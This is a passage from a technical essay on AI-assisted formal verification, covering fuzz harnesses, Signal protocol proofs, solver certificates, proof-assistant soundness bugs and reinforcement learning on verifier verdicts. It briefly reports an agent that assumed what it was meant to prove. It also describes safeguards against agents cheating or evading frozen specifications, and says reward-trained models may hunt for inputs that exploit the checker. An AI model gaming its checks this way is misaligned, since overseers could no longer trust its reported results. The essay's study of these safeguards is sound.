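The percentages are a crude measure. They count only functions that appear in the test itself, but a single call to a parser can run most of a library's code. Two of the fuzz tests score 0%, though they presumably test some code. A high score doesn't guarantee thorough testing either, because a test that calls every function may call them in only one order.

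A verification harness treats its input as a list of instructions. In the example, each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and its argument. Every sequence of operations corresponds to some input, so a theorem about all inputs covers all sequences. The harness must skip illegal operations, such as reading from a closed stream. Otherwise the program could crash by misusing the library, and the theorem would be false even if the library had no bugs.

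One agent writes the rules about order in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For example, the rule that a program may read only from an open stream is

(¬read W open) ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open)),

where G means "always", X means "at the next step", and "A W B" means that A holds until B happens, or forever if it never does. So no read comes before the first open, and after each close no read comes until the next open. Another agent writes the harness, and a final step checks that the harness enforces the rules.

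These harnesses are specifications written by AI, so people have to check them. Lim and colleagues reviewed theirs by hand and found that light inspection was enough, but their published example shows that such a review can miss gaps. The example is supposed to cover every legal use of the library, including reads of up to 64 bytes into a 64-byte buffer. But it calculates each read length as a remainder after division by 64, so the length never exceeds 63. Neither the original fuzz test nor the new harness covers a program that reads a file in chunks of exactly 64 bytes, which is legal. The example also takes the size of each stream from a single byte, so it never opens one longer than 255 bytes.

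These mistakes are easy to correct, and even a flawed harness of this kind covers far more than a single read. It is also harder to prove things about, because the original fuzz test always starts from a fresh stream, while the new harness can make any number of calls, each starting from the state the last one left. The prover therefore needs an invariant that holds between calls. In the example, the invariant is that `pos` never exceeds `size`, and the bug breaks it by moving `pos` to 80 in a 64-byte stream. Lim and colleagues have not proved their harnesses, but released them as challenges for others. They report that running the harnesses as ordinary fuzz tests has already revealed new bugs.

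### Signal's library and the gate between two kinds of agent

Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of `libsignal`, the library that implements the Signal messaging app's protocol. Security needs its own proof, because a messaging program that never crashes may still fail to keep messages secret. The theorems in the paper are about machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design that most phones use.

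Two kinds of agent divide the work. A specification agent, which people guide, writes the definitions and theorem statements in Lean. Once people have approved these, a team of prover agents looks for proofs without further help. A gate between them accepts a proof only if Lean's core confirms that it proves the approved specification.

The gate stops a prover from weakening a definition, or from assuming what it was supposed to prove, as Philipp's ML-KEM agent did, but the specification agent has no such safeguard. If it misunderstands what Signal promises its users and nobody notices, the provers will prove the wrong theorem.

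The result is about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million lines of proof. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read the 26,000 lines in 130 hours, but the 6.5 million lines of proof would take 32,500 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

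The theorems cover two parts of the protocol. The first is PQXDH, a handshake in which two devices agree on their first shared key, with protection against future quantum computers. The second is the Triple Ratchet, which keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. Chaudhuri and colleagues name four properties, which have these usual meanings:

| Property | What an attacker cannot do |
|---|---|
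| Handshake secrecy | learn the key that the handshake produces |
| Authentication | pass as one of the two parties |
| Forward secrecy | read earlier messages after stealing the current keys |
| Post-compromise security | go on reading after a theft, once the devices have exchanged fresh secrets |

Chaudhuri and colleagues give two kinds of proof, symbolic and computational. In general, a symbolic proof assumes that encrypted messages can be read only with the right key, and limits the attacker to a fixed list of operations on messages. A computational proof allows any efficient attacker, and shows that breaking the protocol would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. If the problem turned out to be easy, the proof would still be valid but the messages would no longer be safe.

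Cryptographers had long proved such theorems about protocols on paper. But a program can implement a secure protocol insecurely. For example, the SSH client that accepts every server's key without checking it lacks the authentication that the protocol provides on paper. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first proofs to connect security properties of a protocol with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

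"Unmodified" refers to the library's code, but the theorems do not cover all of that code. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the compiled program in the proof is a small test program that uses `libsignal` for sessions and messages between two people. The program does not cover group chats. Lim and colleagues' question therefore applies here too, since a theorem about a test program covers only what that program does with the library.

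### What both results leave out

| | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Property | the program ends normally | four security properties |
| Specification | existing fuzz tests, converted automatically | written by an agent and approved by people |
| Code covered | 239 test programs | one test program for two-person messaging |
| Processor | RISC-V | AArch64 |
| Proof assistant | Rocq | Lean |
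| Lines of proof | about 180 million | about 6.5 million |

A crash-free program, like a Dafny method without a postcondition, can still give the wrong answer unless its fuzz test checks the output. OpenNET reports that in one case the Anthropic project proved more than the absence of crashes, showing that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format.

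The RISC-V model allows only one thread, meaning one sequence of instructions at a time. Many real programs run several threads that share memory, and a library can fail because one thread frees data that another is still using. The model also requires a program to contain all its libraries, whereas most Linux programs load some of them at startup (dynamic linking). And it assumes that the processor works as described, with no faulty hardware.

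A program that never crashes and always gives the correct output can still leak secrets through its running time. A security theorem can rule out such a leak only if the attacker it describes can measure time. In most protocol proofs, the attacker can read, block and alter messages but cannot measure time, so the theorem would hold even for code with the KyberSlash flaw.

The models of the processor can also contain errors. If a model describes an instruction incorrectly, Rocq can accept a proof that doesn't hold for the real processor. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how a team had AI agents prove the correctness of xv6, a small operating-system kernel. The team used a model of RISC-V written in *Sail*, a language for describing processors. They found and corrected a mistake in how the model handled the bits that record whether a program has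 read or changed a page of memory.

The xv6 work also shows that some of these gaps can be closed. Its theorem covers several processor cores that share memory, devices such as a disk, and sudden loss of power, but each of these needed its own model, which became part of the trusted base. The researchers tested the combined model for conformance but note that the tests do not cover every case.

### Proofs about a copy that the AI wrote

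Anthropic and Google DeepMind each started from the real program, but it is much easier to have an AI model rewrite the program in a proof assistant's language and prove things about the copy. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, described an example of this on social media in 2026. He had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, into Lean and in places into TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, some of which depended on the timing of simultaneous operations.

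Some readers concluded from this that anyone could now verify software with a prompt. Others replied that nobody knew what such proofs were about. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, call the second group half right. They accept that the bugs were real and consider the method an excellent way to find more, because writing a formal model forces people and AI to spell out their assumptions. But they don't think the run showed that the remaining code is correct.

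A mistake in the copy does little harm when the aim is to find bugs. If the copy has a bug that the program lacks, a programmer loses some time looking for it in the program. But if the aim is to prove that there are no bugs, nothing draws attention to the mistake. Suppose a function locks a file and fails to unlock it when an error occurs. If the model leaves the error case out of its copy, Lean will accept a proof that the function always unlocks the file, even though this is false of the program.

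Models make such mistakes. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark in which AI models describe real systems in TLA+. When Claude was asked to describe how the etcd database implements the Raft algorithm, it roughly reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. Claude's description passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In another case, the real program replaced a server's old vote when a new one arrived, while the model's version kept both. Across the leading models, the descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

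Translation can also change the theorem. Tolmach and Klaus cite a deliberately false statement from another benchmark, FaithformBench: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the value by 9. A model trained to translate mathematics into Lean declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows from the translated condition, including 51. The benchmark's developers found silent corrections of this kind in every specially trained translator they tested, most often in those that were best at translating true statements.

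Runtime Verification has a commercial reason to stress how much expertise is still needed, but the benchmark results come from other groups. Newer models may well copy code more faithfully, but a proof about the copy doesn't show whether it matches the original.

Keles goes further and would like people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they proved, about what, and what they had to trust. A bug report is easy for a person to check. Nobody needs to check some parts of a formal proof, but others, such as the definitions, the model and the prover, are hard to check. Because a theorem covers every input, one mistake in those parts can invalidate all of it. CompCert, a verified C compiler, and the seL4 kernel went through years of review, and other researchers built on them, yet both had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software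 tenfold and the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, which is more than reviewers can keep up with.

Kobeissi's study of verified cryptographic libraries supports this advice. Most of the vulnerabilities were in code that the proofs did not cover, and users would have known where to be careful if they had been given a statement of what the proofs covered.

Proofs about machine code are probably a bigger improvement than Keles suggests. Keles considers them a small one because people still have to trust the models of the processor and of Linux. But in a run like Cherny's, the AI writes a new model for every piece of code, and each may be wrong in a different way. All 239 of Anthropic's theorems use the same models of RISC-V and Linux. An error in either model could affect all of them, but reviewers know where to look and can test the models against real machines. The fuzz tests'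 narrow use of each library looks like a bigger weakness of these theorems than the shared models.

### Connecting the copy to the program

Many programs are still too large or too complicated for a proof about their machine code, and a new design may have no machine code yet. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code into the proof assistant's language with an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, rather than with a language model. Researchers can prove such a translator correct one construct at a time, much as CompCert's developers did for their compiler. Correcting a mistake in a rule repairs every translation that used it, whereas a language model's mistakes have to be found one by one.

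Differential fuzzing, which takes less work, runs the program and the copy on the same random inputs and compares the results. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. Each copy had to pass this test on tens of thousands of inputs before an agent tried to prove theorems about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, about 16% of CPython. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

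One of the copied functions calculates how many numbers a Python range contains. The C version uses 64-bit arithmetic, in which a result that is too large starts again from 0. Lean's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so a copy that used them could give the right length where the C code gives a wrong one. The agent therefore defined addition and subtraction operations that overflow in the same way as C's. Every proof about the function assumes that the step between the numbers is not 0, so the proofs don't cover calls with a step of 0.

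Anthropic's project used the same kind of test. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal description of CPython's behaviour. OpenNET reports that the interpreter gave the same result as the real CPython on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The roughly 850 differences all came from known edge cases.

A proof that the program and the copy are equivalent goes further than such tests. The developers of the blockchain Monad describe in *finding bugs that frontier models miss* how they began with a model because they had no program yet, only a written proposal for a rule that makes sure accounts can pay their transaction fees. Within a few weeks, while modelling the rule in Rocq and trying to prove that fees would always be covered, they found a first bug in the design. Once the C++ function that carries out the checks existed,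 they proved it equivalent to the model. Their theorem about the checks therefore also applies to the C++ code, although they still have to trust the compiler that turns it into machine code.

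## Checking a solver's answer that no solution exists

Rocq and Lean checked every step of the proofs about machine code. Verus, Dafny, GNATprove and Frama-C normally rely on a solver instead. They accept code if the solver reports that no values satisfy the formula describing a violation.

When a solver answers "satisfiable", it can list the values it found, and anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula, but an "unsatisfiable" answer has no values to list. A verifier accepts code when the solver answers "unsatisfiable", so a wrong "unsatisfiable" can cause it to accept a false claim.

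*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes such an error in z3, the solver that Verus uses. The formula describes a set of whole numbers that lies within {0, 1, 2, 3}, contains 0, and has four elements when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but z3 returned "unsatisfiable". Verus never sends z3 formulas about such sets, so this bug doesn't affect its results. But researchers have found dozens of other soundness bugs in z3, and when a formula is too long to read, a person can't tell a wrong "unsatisfiable" from a right one.

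Security tools rely on a solver's answer that no solution exists when they report that there is no attack on a protocol. Bug finding has a similar asymmetry, since anyone can rerun an input that crashes a program, but no single run shows that the program never crashes.

A solver can write a certificate that lets a verifier check an answer of "unsatisfiable". The certificate was a closed loop with an odd number of links in the two-colouring problem, but for formulas in general it is a proof of unsatisfiability.

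### A proof in two lines

A SAT solver takes a list of clauses and looks for values that make them all true. Each clause joins variables, or their negations, with "or". These four clauses have no solution:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

With two variables there are only four combinations to try, and each clause rules out one of them. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10^90, so the solver needs an argument instead. In the LRAT format, which many SAT solvers and checkers support, the argument for these clauses takes two lines:

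```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Here 1 stands for x and 2 for y, and a minus sign would mean "not". Each line gives the number of a new clause, the clause itself, a 0, the hints and another 0. The hints are the numbers of the earlier clauses to use, in order. Line 5 adds the clause "x" with hints 1 and 2. Line 6 adds the empty clause with hints 5, 3 and 4. The empty clause is an "or" with no alternatives, so nothing can make it true.

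To check a line, the checker assumes that the new clause is false and goes through the hints. For line 5 it assumes that x is false, and for line 6 it has nothing to assume.

| Line | Clause in the hint | Values so far | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1: x or y | x false | y must be true |
| 5 | 2: x or not y | x false, y true | contradiction, so "x" holds |
| 6 | 5: x | none | x must be true |
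| 6 | 3: not x or y | x true | y must be true |
| 6 | 4: not x or not y | x true, y true | contradiction, so there is no solution |

At each hint, the checker only has to find which alternatives in the clause are still open. If one is left, that alternative must be true. If none is left, the line is correct. In any other case, the checker rejects the proof. For example, if line 5 had the hints 1 and 3, the checker would find clause 3 already true and reject the proof. If clause 4 were missing from the formula, setting x and y to true would be a solution, and no list of hints could complete line 6.

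The older DRAT format has no hints, so the checker has to find the right clauses itself. Checking a single line can take thousands of deductions, and the checker needs elaborate data structures to find them quickly. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT so that an ordinary program could do this search once and write down the hints. Nobody has to trust that program, because a wrong hint only makes the proof fail. The program might turn a faulty DRAT proof into a valid LRAT proof, but this would do no harm, since the final check is against the original formula.

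A checker doesn't have to search for a solution, so it is small enough to prove correct. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built one in Coq (now Rocq) and another in ACL2. They proved in Coq that, for any formula and any list of proof lines, if the checker returns "true", the formula has no solution. This holds even if the lines come from a solver with bugs or from someone trying to cheat. The specification of Philipp's later LRAT checker takes 26 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle.

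LRAT also lets a proof add some clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones. Suppose the formula is just "x or y". The clause "x" doesn't follow, because x could be false and y true. But no clause contains "not x", so changing x to true in any solution gives another solution. Adding a clause like this may remove some solutions but never all of them, so if a proof later reaches the empty clause, the original formula had no solution.

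The certificates can be very large (the longest in Philipp's tests took up 4.6 GB), but checking them is still practical. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) reports that with CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, checking an LRAT proof is now faster than solving the formula.

### Certificates for formulas with numbers

Program verifiers mostly use SMT solvers, whose formulas also contain numbers and data structures. A certificate then needs more kinds of steps. One obligation for `sum_to` is that i is still at most n after a pass through the loop. A violation would require i < n before the pass and i + 1 > n after it. For whole numbers, these conditions mean i ≤ n − 1 and n ≤ i. The certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality, here 1 and 1, and the checker adds them up:

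i + n ≤ n − 1 + i, which simplifies to 0 ≤ −1.

This is false, so no violation exists. The checker only does the addition, because the solver has already found the multipliers. Other steps use equality (if a = b and p(a) holds, then p(b) holds), and lines with LRAT-style hints combine the results.

Philipp's project extended z3 to write such certificates. Where z3 can't justify a step, it marks a hole, and the checkers reject any proof that depends on one. LRAT allows some clauses that don't follow from earlier ones, but this format doesn't. Adding those clauses is safe only if the solver can change a variable's value freely, which it can't always do here because a variable that stands for "n > 5" can't be true while one that stands for "n < 3" is true.

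### Checkers that AI agents wrote and proved correct

AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code, proofs and theories in Philipp's project. People decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which consist of 2,546 lines of Isabelle and 2,538 lines giving the same definitions for Verus. They did not review the agents' 44,653 lines of Isabelle or 87,245 lines of verified Rust.

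Philipp assumes that any agent may make mistakes or try to cheat, and the design has four main safeguards:

- Most certificate formats have two checkers. Agents first write one in Isabelle, with a proof that it never accepts a false certificate. Other agents write a faster one in Rust and verify it with Verus. Only the format for bit patterns and floating-point numbers has a single checker.
- After review, the specifications are frozen. An agent that finds one unworkable can report the problem, but software blocks it from editing the file.
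- Every result comes with a list of what it still assumes, including any skipped proof and any program whose output nobody checks. A tool compares the skipped proofs in the code with the list and reports a failure if they differ.
- A separate agent rebuilds the work from a clean state and reruns every test before it goes into the main version.

The Rust checkers are meant to check z3, but Verus relied on z3 to verify them, which seems circular. Philipp therefore collected every "unsatisfiable" answer that Verus received while verifying the checkers and ran their certificates through the checkers. For nearly all of these answers, he also used the Isabelle checker, whose own proof doesn't depend on z3.

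A certificate shows that a query has no solution, but Verus might have sent the wrong query. The agents therefore wrote a validator that recomputes the last step of Verus's translation and compares the result with the text z3 received. The definitions behind this validator failed four of their six reviews, although the validator had reported complete success each time. In the fourth review, the reviewer wrote a file containing a name that two programs split differently, and the system certified a false result. The agents' tests had missed this because none contained such a name.

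All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed both validation and certification. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the bit-pattern checker accepted the other 16. This took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as Verus had needed for the same packages. The result is weak evidence about other Rust code, because Philipp had designed the format for this code. The three checkers themselves supplied 95% of the queries, and small examples supplied the rest.

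The project also covered clingo, a solver for answer-set programming, in which a user describes a problem as rules and the solver looks for sets of facts that satisfy them, called answer sets. Both checkers accepted certificates from 15,662 of 15,693 runs. In 6,832 of the 15,693 runs, clingo found an answer set, which a program can check without a certificate. The certificates matter more for the other 8,861, in which clingo reported that no answer set existed or that the one it had found was the best possible.

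Philipp also planted defects to see whether the system would accept a false result. The verified checkers did not accept any, but the tools around them let defects through in six places. Philipp has since fixed those six gaps.

A checker that has been proved correct can still display the wrong result. In an early version of one checker, swapping two calls made it print "verified" for every proof it rejected. Verus accepted the change because no contract covered the printed output. The current contracts cover that output, except for the few lines that print it.

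### Solvable formulas with accepted "proofs"

Running the new checkers alongside older tools exposed soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. The three proof checkers were not formally verified, and each accepted a "proof" that a solvable formula has no solution:

| Checker | Formula | A solution | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | (x or y) and (not x or y) | y true | accepts the empty clause without any hints |
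| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | (x or not x) and (not x) | x false | treats "x or not x" as if it forced a value |
| drat-trim | x8 and (not x10) | x8 true, x10 false | reads `-010` as −8 |

The drat-trim fault comes from a programming convention in which a leading zero marks a number as base eight. The checker therefore misread the formula as "x8" and "not x8", and correctly found that these contradict each other.

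Sundance, a new SMT solver that writes proofs, had a similar problem. Its input can contain assumptions that a later command removes. Philipp gave it a file that assumed x = 1, removed that assumption, and then asked whether x = 2 was possible. Sundance ignored the removal, answered "unsatisfiable", and supplied a correct proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the formula supplied with it. Necula's proof-carrying code avoids this mistake by having the recipient work out the statement to be proved from the received program. Philipp's SMT checkers likewise read the original query instead of relying on the solver's version.

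The other four solvers with defects were z3, clasp (the solver inside clingo), Boolector and Bitwuzla. Philipp reported the z3 and clasp bugs on 18 November 2026. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both of its bugs, and z3's maintainers had closed three reports, two of them with a fix.

### Certificates for VeriFast

VeriFast also uses an SMT solver, for instance to decide whether a branch is impossible. Its developers have worked for more than a decade on reducing what users must trust. *Featherweight VeriFast* (2015) proves in Coq that a simplified form of the method is sound for a toy language, meaning that if verification succeeds, no run of the program touches unallocated memory. The proof covers only this simplified form, and the real tool is far larger.

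The later work therefore certifies each run instead of the tool. *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CompCert with VeriFast* (Wils and Jacobs, 2021) describes how VeriFast was extended to write a Coq proof after each successful run on a C program. The proof is about the program's behaviour as defined by CompCert, a verified compiler. *Certifying C program correctness with respect to CH2O with VeriFast* (Wils and Jacobs, 2023) does the same for CH2O, a formal description of C developed by other researchers.

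The Rust version by Jacobs uses hints much as LRAT does. When a program reads a field, VeriFast searches the symbolic heap for the permission and uses the solver to check whether two addresses are equal. It then records the position of the permission it found, for example `ConsumeChunk(1)` for the second item in the heap, counting from 0. Rocq repeats the run using these positions, so it doesn't need to search. It still has to prove that the addresses match, but a short, fixed list of proof steps is meant to be enough.

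This early version doesn't yet support loops, structs or lemmas, all of which `append_tail` uses. Jacobs demonstrates it on a program that reverses a linked list. The formal description of Rust behind it also has a known error, which is that it treats every local variable as available until the function ends, although Rust may reuse the variable's memory earlier. A program that uses a variable's memory after Rust has reused it could therefore pass.

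### Soundness bugs in Lean, Rocq and Verus

Most of these approaches end with a proof assistant, so a bug in its core, or kernel, could undermine them. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof used two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a type definition. Nanoda did check it, but the proof had an expression there that triggered a different bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a bug report.

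Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as evidence against storing proofs for a second program to check. Paulson compares a stored proof to a spare car that is towed on a trailer and then breaks down too, and knows of no case of an independent checker catching an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI researcher had used AI to find further bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These cases came from a deliberate search for bugs, not from anyone's real proof, but they show that a second checker helps.

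Using a second checker such as Nanoda doesn't always help, though. The notes for Lean 4.34.0 describe three more ways to prove a false statement, all found by OpenAI's models. Nanoda caught attacks based on the first but accepted those based on the second. The third was outside the kernel's logic. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a specially built proof could overflow a counter in Lean's runtime, corrupt memory and get a false statement accepted. Nanoda was immune because it doesn't use that runtime.

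The display can also be wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying checkmarks beside a few lines of nonsense. The cause was a bug in a function that splits text, not in the kernel.

Rocq had several soundness bugs too. Its termination check has to reject recursive definitions that never end, because they could define a number equal to itself plus one, from which any statement follows. Rocq (2025) lists a repair to this check in version 9.1, and in 2026 VulnCheck described another definition that the check wrongly accepts. The check missed a value that grew when two functions called each other, because it looked only at functions that call themselves.

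A bug from August 2026 is more worrying for anyone who relies on lists of assumptions. Rocq arranges types in levels to prevent paradoxes, and the bug partly disabled this safeguard. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* warns that the bug allows a proof of a false statement without any axioms, and that Rocq's command for listing assumptions reports none. The liblzma researchers used such a list to detect anything their agents had assumed without proof, but it would not reveal a proof that exploited this bug. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records a fix in Fedora's packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

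Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the version of Verus used for the project. Two let a program define a recursive type that Verus should reject, and in the third Verus treats two different bit-shift expressions as equal. Each bug lets Verus verify a false postcondition in an ordinary Rust program. Certificates can't catch these errors, because Verus makes the mistake before it writes the query, and z3 then answers the query correctly.

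*AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts Dafny, whose results depend on a large solver with a history of bugs, with Lean, which has a small kernel, and rates Lean's assurance as significantly higher. I think that rating is still right after the bugs of 2026, because nearly all of the Lean bugs needed input built to exploit them, and users can check the same proof with several independent kernels. But a model trained with rewards for accepted proofs may search for such input, so AI-written proofs need the extra checks more than human ones do. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends a few tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. As of November, nobody had run them systematically on the hundreds of Lean files OpenAI had released with its mathematics papers.

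### Where the checking stops

Philipp's list of what remains trusted is long, and some items have much better protection than others:

| Still trusted | What could go wrong | Protection in Philipp's project |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | a rule allows a false conclusion | review by people and by agents looking for counterexamples |
| Programs that read the input | the checker sees a different formula | for most, a second program and comparison on random inputs |
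| Isabelle's kernel | it accepts an invalid proof | a second checker verified with Verus |
| Compilers | the running checker differs from the proved one | different compilers for the two checkers |
| Verus's translation of Rust | it produces the wrong obligations | deliberate changes to verified code |
| Tools that protect the specifications | an agent gets around them | tests with planted defects |

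The input readers look like a weak point, because no person has read their code and the one for bit patterns has no second version. When Philipp deliberately put 18 faults into the bit-pattern reader, the agents' original tests missed 15, including three that could have led to false results. The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

Compilers are also a risk. Philipp's fast checkers depend on the Rust compiler, and Faisal (2026), in *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, reports that a five-line program in the supposedly safe part of Rust could read memory it had already freed.

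The two checkers are also not fully independent, because almost all the agents used the same model and may misread a specification in the same way. Different kernels and solvers check the proofs, which limits the effect of shared errors there, but the specifications and input readers have no similar safeguard.

Lean's developers have tried to remove the need to trust its kernel. In October 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche that would let it accept a contradiction. A bug in Lean's compiler could still affect the running program, so the developers also had AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Users can now check a proof with all of Lean's kernels using one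 command, though this doesn't yet work for the largest projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines.

Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept an invalid proof. Other kernels can check the same proof, and an error would then go undetected only if all of them missed it. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from its axioms, and more checkers can't remove this assumption. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A stronger theory could prove that set theory is consistent, but that proof would assume that the stronger theory is consistent.

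*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that if a theory proves that a program never does something forbidden, the theory's consistency is enough to guarantee that the claim is true of the program as the theory models it. If the program did break the rule on some input, the run up to that point would have a finite number of steps, so the theory could also prove, step by step, that the program breaks the rule. The theory would then have proved a contradiction, which a consistent theory can't do.

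Consistency is itself a claim that no solution exists, since it means that no list of proof steps ends in a contradiction. One such list would refute it, and anyone could check that list, but any certificate that no such list exists rests on another assumption. Still, the bugs described above all came from programs that implement or apply the rules, not from a contradiction in set theory, so extra checking is much more useful for those programs.

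## Training a model on a verifier's verdict

In the cases so far, a rejected proof led to another attempt but did not change the model. Developers can also use verdicts to train the model. The model writes many proofs or programs, a verifier accepts some of them, and training makes the model more likely to produce output like the accepted ones. Nobody has to label anything by hand, and with a sound verifier no false proof counts as a success.

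### From verdicts to updates

One way to train a model on a verifier's verdicts is imitation, in which developers collect the accepted attempts and train the model to reproduce them. The other is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a number called a reward, and training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

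Suppose the model makes K attempts at a task. The reward rᵢ is 1 if the verifier accepts attempt i and 0 if it doesn't. In simple form, the update is

change in weights = step size × average over i of (rᵢ − m) × gᵢ,

where the weights are the numbers that determine the model's output, m is the mean reward of the K attempts, and gᵢ is the change in the weights that would make attempt i more likely. If the verifier accepts two of eight attempts, m is 0.25. Each accepted attempt then has a factor of 0.75 and each rejected one a factor of −0.25. GRPO, a widely used method, also divides these factors by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes them about 1.73 and −0.58.

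If the verifier rejects all eight attempts, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. All the factors are then 0, and the weights don't change. The same happens if it accepts all eight. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, gives the chance of a group with both outcomes as

1 − p^K − (1−p)^K,

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For eight attempts, this is 99% when p is 50%, but only about 8% when p is 1%. Imitation has the same problem, because a task without an accepted attempt provides nothing to imitate.

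Training needs tasks that the model solves only some of the time. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) describes a way to keep producing them. A model proposes new specifications, a solver tries to write code that Verus accepts, and the results train the solver and guide the next round of proposals.

### SAFE and AlphaVerus

*Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes SAFE, a system that uses imitation. Fewer than 500 Rust files verified with Verus were public at the time, too few to train on. GPT-4o therefore rewrote small existing programs in the part of Rust that Verus supports, and models added specifications. GPT-4o also wrote accepted proofs for more than a thousand functions after a month of non-stop use.

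Chen and colleagues trained an open model, DeepSeekCoder, on these proofs. They then had it write more proofs, trained it on the ones Verus accepted, and repeated this for three rounds, ending with 9,706 verified functions. They also trained the model to correct rejected proofs. When a function eventually got an accepted proof, they gave the model an earlier failed attempt and Verus's error message, and trained it to produce the accepted proof.

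On 139 tasks with human-written specifications, the model succeeded on its first attempt 9.4% of the time before training. That rate rose to 32.4% after the first round of training, 42.5% after the second and 43.2% after the third. With ten attempts per task and ten repairs of each attempt, the final model solved 70.5% of the tasks.

The specifications in the training data mattered a lot, because a vacuous one has a trivial proof that teaches the model little. Chen and colleagues kept only specifications that accepted at least 80% of the correct test outputs and rejected at least 60% of the altered ones. When they used unfiltered specifications for the newest proofs in the last round, the first-attempt success rate fell from 42.5% to 30.2%, although Verus had accepted every proof in the training data. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a successor that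 started from SAFE's roughly 10,000 programs, generated millions more, and kept those that Verus accepted.

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) changes the prompts without updating the model's weights. Llama 3.1 70B translates Dafny programs into Rust with Verus annotations, and later prompts use the accepted translations as examples. When all the translations of a program fail, the system searches through revisions, prioritizing those with more verified functions and fewer errors.

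Aggarwal and colleagues then gave the model 85 specifications from a verified version of HumanEval and asked for code and proofs. With 256 attempts per task, it solved 11.8% without the collected examples, 27.1% with them, and 32.9% when it also searched through revisions. The same examples raised GPT-4o's score from 27.1% to 37.7%, so other models can benefit from them without training.

### Training and search in Tan's thesis

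Tan's May 2026 MIT master's thesis studies reinforcement learning in Dafny and a search procedure in Lean. In the first training run, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made eight attempts at each of 618 programming exercises with fixed specifications. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. On 265 other exercises, the mean reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Given the partial credit for compiling, Dafny verified between 53% and 58% of the outputs at that peak.

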